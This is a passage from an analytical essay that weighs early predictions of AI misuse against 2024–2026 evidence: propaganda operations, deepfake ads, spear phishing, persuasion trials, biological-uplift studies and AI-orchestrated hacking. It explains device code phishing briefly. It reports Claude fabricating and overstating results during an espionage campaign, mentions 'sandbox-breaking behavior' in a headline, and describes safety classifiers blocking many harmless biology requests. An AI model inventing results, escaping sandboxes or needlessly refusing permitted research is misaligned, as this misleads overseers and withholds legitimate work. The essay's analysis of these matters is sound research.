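Some propagandists did start using language models to write articles. In 2024 OpenAI banned accounts from Iran that were writing long articles about politics in the United States and Britain, and traced the articles to five websites, according to OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024). A later Iranian effort got some of its stories published by real news outlets. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes how operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 stories for small and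 medium-sized outlets around the world. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the copy "looked and felt and read authentic".

These stories appeared from July 2025 to early October 2026, at a rate of fewer than two a week. One competent freelancer could have written that many. ChatGPT may have helped the operatives write fluent English and keep seven invented people distinct, but the operation didn't need the mass production that OpenAI had worried about. Most of the stories were about relations between the United States and Iran, and they appeared more often after war broke out between them in February 2026, as CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports.

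Another operation relied on copied articles rather than generated ones. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* that it had banned Russian accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, which called itself an expert community based in Israel. OpenAI sampled 36 articles that the institute's website had published under experts' names. According to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, the site's operators had copied 34 of them from elsewhere online and attached the wrong author to some. Delip Rao had said in 2019 that fake news is mostly pieced together from existing stories. This operation still worked that way seven years later, even though its promoters had a far better text generator than GPT-2.

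### Impersonation

OpenAI's second worry was that people would use models to impersonate others online. In the threat reports, operators mostly posed as invented people. One group of accounts that OpenAI traced to China posed as Chinese immigrants in America, including students, mothers, clerks and investors. They wrote to a YouTuber to encourage a former Chinese police officer living in the United States to talk about American policy failures. OpenAI considered this a new tactic because the operators were trying to influence somebody who already had an audience.

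Most fakes of real people are images and videos, which other kinds of model produce. Before the 2026 midterm elections, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released a fake video of the Texas Democrat James Talarico reciting posts he had written years before, with the label "AI generated" in small type in a corner. In Georgia, the campaign of the Republican Mike Collins made a video in which his opponent, Senator Jon Ossoff, appears to say he has only ever seen a farm on Instagram. The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* reports both examples and adds that no federal rule restricts AI in political messages.

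OpenAI only partly predicted these videos. Its post mentioned faked audio and video, but as a related technology, and OpenAI was worried about impersonators who hide their role. The campaigns that made these videos acknowledged them, and the committee's spokeswoman defended the Talarico video when a journalist asked about it.

Anonymous fakes can be more damaging during breaking news, when nobody yet knows what happened. After immigration enforcement agents killed Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, people posted AI-made images and clips of events that never happened. Journalists normally catch fakes, but some mainstream news outlets and at least one member of Congress circulated one that showed Pretti on his knees with an agent's pistol at his head, according to Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool*.

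Ahmed and his colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

### Abusive and fake posts

Short posts suit language models better than articles do. Eric Zelikman pointed out in 2019 that a model could word each fake comment differently, so that nobody would notice they came from one source. Operators have since done this repeatedly. The Iranian group behind the five websites also ran accounts on X for more than a dozen invented people. OpenAI banned the group from its services in August 2024. *STORM-2035* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how, by June 2025, the group was again generating short comments in batches and posting them from accounts posing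 as residents of the countries concerned.

In June 2026, OpenAI described two Chinese operations that used ChatGPT to write online comments. Staff at a private technology company that served provincial governments probably ran the first. They also used ChatGPT to draw comic strips, and their comments and comics blamed AI data centres for higher electricity prices. The second operation criticised American tariffs, repeated antisemitic tropes and harassed Chinese dissidents. One user in that operation called its accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on one dissident for the first group, but it wrote large batches of comments for the second.

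OpenAI put these operations in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which grades influence operations by how far they spread, because they stayed on one platform and ordinary users did not pick up their content. Most posts received little or no response. OpenAI reported that the operations had failed even though it had some interest in making its opponents look formidable, since it builds data centres and the second operation was linked to a network that spread false claims about ChatGPT.

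Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, had explained such failures two years earlier. He told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped propagandists write more and translate better, but did not put their posts in front of people in a credible way. All the operations he was discussing mixed AI text with human writing.

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who became a critic of the company, is more worried. In The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections*, she said that covert campaigns had become very cheap to run and better made than was possible in 2016. She added that an operator can keep changing a post slightly until some versions get past a platform's moderators. Haugen and Nimmo are talking about different obstacles. A post that gets past moderators still has to reach people, and platforms mainly show them what others respond to.

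Graphika, a company that maps social networks, studied three China-linked groups of accounts on X before the midterms. CNA reports that most of the attention these accounts drew came from within their own circles. A Russian operation known as Doppelgänger tried to get outside attention by posting in bulk. In early October, it used more than 50 fake accounts and over 1,000 automated ones to publish more than 150,000 posts about elections in the United States, Israel and France.

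However, the argument that models only make text easier to produce is out of date. The first Chinese group also had ChatGPT write code to automate logins and manage accounts on several platforms, and used it to edit reports on how Facebook's recommendation system worked and how to avoid having accounts noticed. The group was using the model to help with distribution, an obstacle that sceptics in 2019 thought a text generator wouldn't help with. This hadn't worked by June 2026.

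### Spam, phishing and fraud

OpenAI's prediction about phishing has held up best. Fred Heiding and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, emailed 101 volunteers and recorded who clicked a link. Spear phishing means tailoring a message to one person, which used to take an attacker time for each victim. Generic spam got 12 percent of recipients to click. Tailored messages written by human experts got 54 percent, and so did those from AI models that researched each person and wrote the message without help. With about 25 people in each group, the true rates could easily differ from these by twenty points, but the gap between generic and tailored messages is too large to be due to chance.

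Reducing the effort of writing a message directly helps phishers, because they need only one person to click once, while propagandists need an audience to believe and repeat something. If tailoring takes almost no effort, an attacker can send everyone the kind of message that used to be worth writing only for valuable targets.

By 2026 attackers were using models to carry out most of an operation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. The group's Claude-based system chose and registered web domains, set up the servers, sent the phishing emails and checked which victims had fallen for them. A human stepped in mainly to improve the instructions. Rao had doubted in 2019 that better writing would help spammers, because filters also check where a message comes from, but the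 Russian group had automated the setup of its domains and servers too.

The group's main method was device code phishing. Some services let people log in on a television or printer by typing a short code into a web page on another device. The attacker starts a login, sends the code to the victim and persuades them to enter it on the genuine page, which gives the attacker access to the victim's account. The group copied email from at least eight organisations this way, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute.

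Ordinary criminals use the models too. Anthropic mentions a network of fake dating apps that defrauded their users. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) opens its case studies with romance scams, in which a fraudster fakes affection for someone and then asks for money. These scams take weeks of conversation with each victim, which a chatbot can supply cheaply.

It is still unclear how much fraud AI has added. Anthropic assesses how much a model helps attackers by the speed, scale and depth of an attack, but it can't observe the same attackers working without a model. It also says it chose its cases because they were notable rather than typical. Victims seldom learn who or what wrote to them, so a rise in reported losses would not show how much of the increase AI had caused.

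### The elections of 2024 and 2026

The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) says the 2024 American presidential election "was supposed to be the 'first AI election'". Experts had warned that deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud would overwhelm voters.

The year before, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that such fears were overblown, because demand and distribution limit how much misinformation people consume. They reasoned that the internet already holds far more of it than anyone reads, so a machine that adds to the supply would change less than one might expect. Most people see little misinformation, and the minority who see a lot tend to seek it out because it suits what they already believe. Better-made fakes would also add little, because crude ones already satisfy that demand.

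Most observers later agreed that AI had not decided the 2024 elections. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections that *Wired* had collected that year. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and thought people could have made most of the deceptive items cheaply without AI. Simon and Altay restated their case in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), though the "Yet" in the title implies that this could change.

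The midterms of November 2026 were a harder test, since the tools were better and campaigns used them openly. By May, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 33 ads made or altered with AI, on which about $20 million had been spent. The totals rose to 164 ads and just under $80 million by early September, and to close to 300 ads and more than $187 million shortly before the vote. The equivalent spending in 2024 was about $50,000. According to Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), researchers looked for disclaimers and news reports and also flagged suspicious ads themselves. They consider the totals too low, because 69 percent of the ads found by September carried no disclaimer and others must have gone unnoticed.

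More than 90 percent of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Talarico won his Senate race, and Abdul El-Sayed won his in Michigan after an AI-generated ad showed him laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". According to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), strategists from both parties thought the ads had made little difference. Basil Smikle, a Democrat, blamed their absurdity. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican, could not remember any of them, but he expected that by 2028 viewers would be unable to tell that such ads were AI-generated.

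This is weak evidence. In March, strategists had told reporters that the ads appeared to be effective, also without measurements. Many polls had predicted the Democrats' landslide, so a Republican ad could have shifted some votes even though its candidate lost. Ken Paxton's supporters ran an AI-generated video of his Republican rival, John Cornyn, dancing with a Democratic congresswoman. Paxton beat Cornyn in the primary and then lost to Talarico, but neither result shows what effect AI-generated videos had. To measure an ad's effect, someone would have to show it in some randomly chosen areas and not in others.

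The spending figures help explain why cheap production matters less than one might think. Showing the ads cost an average of over $600,000 each, and AI does not lower that cost. A campaign with money for airtime could always afford to make a misleading commercial.

Foreign governments had little visible effect on the election. American intelligence agencies found attempts by Russia, Iran and others to influence it, but these seemed minimal and did not surge around election day. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told CNA that some attempts might have been stopped quietly and others might come to light much later. Saifuddin Ahmed of Nanyang Technological University said it was too early to know whether safeguards had worked, partly because researchers depend on social media companies for data.

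Saifuddin thought the greater danger was a slow loss of trust, which no election result would show. Once people know that videos can be fake, they can dismiss real ones. In a survey by the University of California, San Diego, about 61 percent of Americans were concerned that deepfakes had affected the election. The survey didn't measure how many people were deceived, and warnings about AI may have caused as much of the concern as AI itself.

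OpenAI had seen some of this distrust as useful. In 2019, Solaiman and colleagues hoped that staged release would give people time to become slightly more suspicious of what they read. This suspicion protects readers from fabricated stories but also makes them slower to believe true ones, and nobody has established which effect is larger.

### What the persuasion trials measured

The best controlled evidence on models' ability to change opinions comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, funded the work. Earlier research had found that AI systems were on average no more persuasive than people.

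In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, apart from a group of random online workers who could earn £10. The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

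| Human persuaders | Number | Rise in agreement over the control group, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them. They could also see what it would have said at any point in their own past conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The gap closed only when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed. Without that limit, the AI wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half.

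The extra words made the model more persuasive because they contained more claims. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation and a restricted one about 12. Across all groups, the number of claims closely correlated with how much opinions changed. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell which claims were inaccurate, since the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether they felt their partner had lied.

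In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The researchers' statement that AI was more than three times as effective refers to these increases, not to the total amount donated.

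These results are much stronger than anything OpenAI had in 2019, but they overstate what a campaign could achieve. The policy conversations lasted 14 minutes on average, and participants were paid to take part. When the researchers contacted them again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on giving had also disappeared.

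Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters and one in a hundred stays for a full conversation. If the AI raises agreement among those 1,000 people by 12.9 points, average agreement among all 100,000 rises by about 0.13 of a point, and little of that is left ten months later. The effect of a conversation on the eve of an election would not have time to fade, but the campaign would still have reached very few people. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is.

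The difficulty of finding an audience would do less to stop a chatbot company that wanted its model to favour one side, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to these companies' models every week. So far, though, most users don't seem to ask for political advice. According to Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, 8 percent of American adults in a Pew survey had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, and people who ask chatbots about politics mostly want facts rather than opinions.

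### Harms missing from the list

The economics of online advertising explain the harm that Clark said OpenAI had missed, low-grade text produced for money. Website owners can earn a small sum each time a page shows an advertisement, whether or not the visitor likes or believes the page. If a site earns $2 per thousand views, an article that costs $20 to write needs 10,000 views to pay for itself, but one that costs a cent needs only five. At that cost, almost any page is worth publishing if a search engine sends it a few readers.

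OpenAI was right that cheaper writing would matter, but it expected the effect among propagandists, for whom writing was not the main expense. Writing was the main expense for owners of the kind of website that is now filled with AI text. NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, counted 49 sites in May 2023 that consisted mostly of unsupervised AI text. Two years later, it counted more than 1,200. These counts miss sites that hide their use of AI well, and they don't measure the harm, which is spread across many readers who each waste a few minutes and writers who lose work.

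OpenAI listed only harms that involve a malicious user, so it left out models that mislead people who ask honest questions. Kevin Greene of Princeton University tested chatbots and Google's AI summaries on when, where and how to vote and who was eligible. Bode and Groome report that most answers were right about 92 to 95 percent of the time, and that accuracy was lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. A voter who gets a wrong answer could miss the deadline even if nobody tried to deceive them.

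### Predictions and outcomes

The delays below run from February 2019 to the cases described above, so earlier ones may exist.

| Prediction | Outcome by late 2026 | Delay | Remaining dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading news articles | State-backed groups wrote them with ChatGPT, in modest numbers and with little known effect | About five years | Whether cheaper writing helps groups that can already copy or commission articles |
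| Impersonation | Invented personas are routine in influence operations, and campaigns openly used fake videos of opponents | Five years for personas, seven for large-scale political advertising | Whether fakes change votes, and how much they reduce trust in real evidence |
| Abusive or faked posts | Operators produced them in bulk, but ordinary users mostly ignored them | About five years | Whether models will also solve the problem of distribution |
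| Spam and phishing | Tailored messages matched human experts in a small trial, and a Russian group automated most of its phishing | Five years for the trial, about seven for the Russian operation | How much fraud would have happened without AI |
| Low-grade content for advertising money (not predicted) | More than 1,200 AI-written news sites by 2025 | About four years to the first count | How much harm it does, and to whom |

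## Biological weapons in test scores and laboratory trials

Investigators can count scams and propaganda campaigns, even if they cannot tell how many depended on AI, but serious biological attacks are so rare that counting them is of little use. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely people were, in any given year, to cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000. The median answer was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems. Five years without such an epidemic would be almost no help in deciding which figure was right, because the chance of that happening is about 98.5 percent at the lower risk and 93 percent at the higher one.

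The two sides have therefore argued mainly about experiments. They ask, as Delip Rao did about GPT-2, whether a model adds anything to the tools people already have and whether it removes the obstacle that was stopping them.

### The missing comparison with a search engine

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023), by Emily Soice and colleagues, describes an early test of this risk. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had no scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how somebody might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four possible pathogens and gave general advice about obtaining them. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would put such pathogens within reach of people with little or no laboratory training.

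In July 2023, Dario Amodei told a United States Senate subcommittee that some steps in making a biological weapon required knowledge that people could not find through Google or in textbooks. He said that models could supply only part of this knowledge so far, but that extending the trend suggested a substantial risk that they would supply all of it within two to three years. His warning was more precise than OpenAI's in 2019 because he named the obstacle and gave a time frame, mid-2025 to mid-2026.

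Critics of the MIT exercise objected that it had no comparison group that used only the internet. A student who learns a pathogen's name from a chatbot might have found it in an encyclopaedia within the same hour. Kapoor and colleagues later found the same gap in most research on misuse.

Two studies in early 2024 tested whether language models help people plan biological attacks. One was *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), by Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of RAND, an American research organisation. Teams of three people spent up to seven weeks planning an attack in one of four fictional scenarios, with a limit of 80 hours per person. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. Experts then graded the plans for feasibility. The grades showed no statistically significant difference between the groups,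 meaning that chance could explain any gap. The models gave some troubling answers, but these mostly repeated information already online.

OpenAI's study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), had 100 participants: 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. The participants answered questions about each stage of creating a biological threat, and graders scored the answers out of 10. Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness than biologists without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41.

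OpenAI called this at most a mild uplift and said that none of the differences was statistically significant. Because it had compared many scores, some of which could differ widely by chance, it required stronger evidence for each difference. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who more often accuses AI companies of hype, thought this correction was too strict and found the results worrying. With about 25 biologists in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest real effect, but it gave no clear evidence of a large one.

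Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who had worked on the 2023 exercise and had warned about AI and pandemics for years, later ran a small test, described in Esvelt (2025), *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*. He asked graduate-trained biologists to predict the consequences of a new kind of catastrophic biological threat. A report describing the threat was about to be published, so neither a model nor a search engine could yet repeat its conclusions. The ten biologists who used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were not significantly more accurate than those who used web search, so the result did not support Esvelt's warnings.

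All of these studies tested what people could write. Making a biological agent also takes manual skill that nobody learns from reading alone, and a good written plan may fail in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published research and found few studies of practical laboratory work, all of which were short or had at most ten participants.

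### A test that virologists fail

Biologists also have practical knowledge that textbooks leave out, such as what to change when an experiment goes wrong. Jasper Götting and colleagues tried to measure this with the Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025. It has 322 questions about laboratory problems, many with photographs. Virologists answered only questions in their own specialities and could use the internet, yet they averaged 22.1 percent. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent and outscored 94 percent of the virologists. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.4 percent, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the risk evaluations in the model's system card.

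The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert had estimated that the yearly risk of a major epidemic would be five times higher if a model matched a leading team of virologists on a test. The model o3 did this years earlier than most forecasters had expected. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk had already risen that much. But an expert who learned that a model had passed so soon could also conclude that the test was a worse measure of danger than it had seemed.

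The second reading has some support. The virologists who scored 22 percent run working laboratories, where they can look again, repeat an experiment or ask a colleague. A written test measures none of this. So people can do the work without knowing the answers to hard questions, and knowing the answers may not be enough to do it. Hong and colleagues also point out that experts wrote the questions in technical language. A beginner may not know enough to ask such a question or to notice a wrong answer.

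SecureBio, a nonprofit that helped to create the test, emphasises the trend over any single result. Its Bio Capabilities Index combines a model's results on several biological tests into one score. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that models are becoming useful across more of the work that a biological attack would involve, which lowers a barrier that once took years of training to cross. But if every test in the index shares a weakness, the combined score has it as well. A rising index is good evidence that models give better answers, but only indirect evidence that more people could use those answers.

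### Safeguards before proof

Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their safeguards in 2025 without proof that their models could help anyone make a weapon. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections designed for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic said it had not established that Opus 4 could give such help, but could no longer rule it out. The protections include classifiers that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones, and better security against theft of the model's weights.

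Anthropic had some evidence from its own trial, in which people who drafted plans with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet. This gain was larger than the one OpenAI had found with GPT-4, but both gains were in written work.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. It treated the system as "High" in biology and chemistry under its own safety policy, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. A model is "High" if it gives people with basic training meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, small gains from one model to the next add up. In the staged release of GPT-2, OpenAI had instead compared each size with the one before.

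Anthropic decided to act first largely because of timing. Hong and colleagues began their laboratory trial, which included Opus 4, in June 2025, a month after Anthropic released the model. They published in February 2026. If Anthropic had waited for their results, it would have had to hold the model back for nine months or release it without the protections. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey also estimated that safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders would together cut the yearly risk from 1.5 percent to 0.4 percent.

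Biologists bear much of the burden of these precautions, because a classifier that blocks weapons research also blocks some medical research. Since June 2026 Anthropic has offered its most capable models in two versions. Anyone can use Fable, which has strict safeguards in biology and computer security, while only vetted organisations can use Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August, about two months after the first Fable appeared, Anthropic cut its biology blocks by about 85 percent because they stopped too many harmless requests. Anthropic continued to block work in virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons.

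Biology blocks fell again in November, when Fable 5.2 blocked about 40 percent fewer requests in early testing than the previous version, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. It still blocked most biology research tasks and passed them to Opus 5 to answer. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, many of the earlier blocks inconvenienced researchers without making anybody safer. The company may still have been right to start strictly, because it can quickly loosen a classifier but can't take back an answer.

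### What 153 beginners did in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran the largest and longest trial so far of whether language models help beginners with real laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board but no authority over its design.

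All 153 participants received four hours of training in using language models. A random draw then gave 77 of them the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 the internet alone, with chatbots and AI search summaries blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, so refusals from those filters could not explain a poor result.

The researchers set five tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus, using a harmless virus. They stated the goal of each task but gave no method, and participants had to pick the right materials from a stock list that also contained irrelevant ones. Assessors did not know which group had produced the samples. Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, which was whether a participant completed the three core tasks.

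Only nine people did so, four with the models and five without. The table compares this result with what the researchers assumed when planning the trial and what a panel of experts and superforecasters predicted.

| Share completing the three core tasks | With language models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% | 2.1 |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% | 2.3 |
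| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.8 |

The forecasters were wrong about both groups, partly because they underestimated how hard the work was. They had predicted almost twice the success rate that beginners with only the internet achieved. They may also have overestimated the models, but nine successes are too few to tell. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecast of 2.3. The researchers calculated that the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

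Participants who had the models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others. This difference just missed statistical significance, but it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (79.7 percent compared with 62.5 percent). Participants with the models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

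Because so few people finished, the researchers broke the later tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The group with the models was ahead at 21 of them. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers also combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. Their best estimate was that language models make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect and a lower chance of success, but the researchers put the probability of a benefit at about 85 percent.

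The trial is strong evidence against treating test scores as a measure of what beginners can do. o3 had outscored 94 percent of virologists on the written test, but 73 of the 77 participants with access to it and rival models failed to complete the core tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video can show how to handle equipment. In one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and their users requested the correct ones no more often than the internet group did. Over the eight weeks, the models' users came to think less of them, while the internet group grew more convinced that the models would have helped.

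A sceptic may fairly infer that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists. The result also counts against the early part of Amodei's forecast, since two years after his testimony the models had not supplied everything a beginner was missing. But the evidence fits a modest benefit better than none, and it does not rule out a doubling on the main measure.

Someone who takes the warnings seriously can point out that the trial tested inexperienced users as well as models. Two-fifths of the group with models never uploaded a photograph, though the models could interpret pictures. But people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so heavier use alone would not have helped. Hong and colleagues suspect that using the models effectively takes more skill than four hours of training can give. They warn against treating their result as a worst-case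 estimate, because models will improve and people will become more familiar with them.

Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be for an attacker. The researchers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, simplified some of the work and let participants do each task separately instead of carrying one project from beginning to end. This makes the low completion rate more reassuring about complete beginners working alone, but it is less reassuring about people with some training, who can judge a model's advice and were not in the trial. In 2026 Anthropic found it hard to say whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could misuse its newer Mythos 5, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of comparable size with models from 2026.

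### Known weapons and new ones

By 2026 Anthropic had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a weapon that already exists. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could stand in for the experts whose shortage limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic updated the CB-2 threshold in its August risk report.

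In April, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, though it called the catastrophic risk in this category "very low but not negligible", according to *CB Threat Models*, another outside summary of the model's card. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. Three weeks later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, it reached the same conclusion about that model, and said it had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

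These statements are firmer than the one about Opus 4, which Anthropic had only been unable to clear. They can still be consistent with the laboratory trial, because the models are about a year newer and a person with a basic technical background may know more than the trial's beginners did. But the trial does not directly support CB-1, since it found no clear gain in completed work.

For CB-2, Anthropic relies heavily on exercises in which experts work on harmless problems that require similar thinking. *The Rice Blast Experiment Buried in Fable 5's Safety Report* (2026) describes one from June. Anthropic recruited six biologists with doctorates, some specialists in plant disease and others general microbiologists, and paired each with an experienced user of language models. Each pair had 16 hours to work with Mythos 5 on defending crops against a pathogen. Comparing specialists with generalists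 is a sensible way to see whether a model can replace rare knowledge, but with only six pairs, one unusually able biologist could change the result.

Anthropic announced the next version on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The system card, whose main findings Mowshowitz quotes, describes a larger exercise with two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals, with 16 participants in each. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Opus 5.5. Thirteen participants in the first scenario and 14 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

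No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, in this exercise or earlier ones. A team of specialists in bacterial viruses wrote the report with the highest overall rating. Anthropic found the model very capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. The model cited loosely relevant papers and overstated the originality of small variations on existing work.

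Saving fifteen days on a report does not bring a weapon fifteen days closer if graders consider the report unworkable. If new weapons are rare because few people have the necessary judgement, the feasibility score matters more than the time savings, and it supports Anthropic's decision. But an expert who already has that judgement could discard the model's bad ideas and still benefit from the time savings, which nearly doubled between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. The savings are also estimates, and people tend to overrate how much AI helps them, as METR found with Anthropic's own staff.

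Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but he wanted to know what higher number would have changed the company's mind. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses these models share, which could suddenly make a model much more useful to an attacker. He doubts that exercises of this kind would reveal this in advance.

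## Computer hacking, from disputed claims to documented break-ins

Evidence about hacking has arrived faster than evidence about biological weapons, and more of it comes from outside the AI companies. This is because researchers can let a model attack a program on an isolated computer and see whether it succeeds, but they cannot release a pathogen to test a model's advice. Companies that suffer a break-in may also notice and report it.

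A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use to crash it, steal data or take control. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Programmers remove a vulnerability with a patch, a correction that users must install. A model may be good at finding vulnerabilities but bad at exploiting them, and some of the disputes since 2025 have come from treating the two as one skill.

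### A spying campaign with few published details

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had shut down a spying operation by a group it called GTG-1002. Anthropic was confident that the group worked for the Chinese state. The group had used Claude to attack about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a handful of them. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, including searching for weaknesses, writing exploits and sorting the stolen data. Humans chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic believed this was the first documented large cyberattack without substantial human intervention.

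The report also described Claude's failures. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its claims. The attackers relied mostly on openly available hacking tools. Anthropic corrected its summary of the case a day after publishing it. It had written that the AI made thousands of requests per second. At the peak, the AI had actually made thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

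Security researchers objected mainly to what Anthropic's report left out. Such reports usually list indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses that let other organisations check whether the same group attacked them. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, pointed out that this one had none, and that existing defences could already detect the techniques it described. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had accelerated or how often humans had to step in. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes both, as well as Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, who replied that the company had shared indicators privately.

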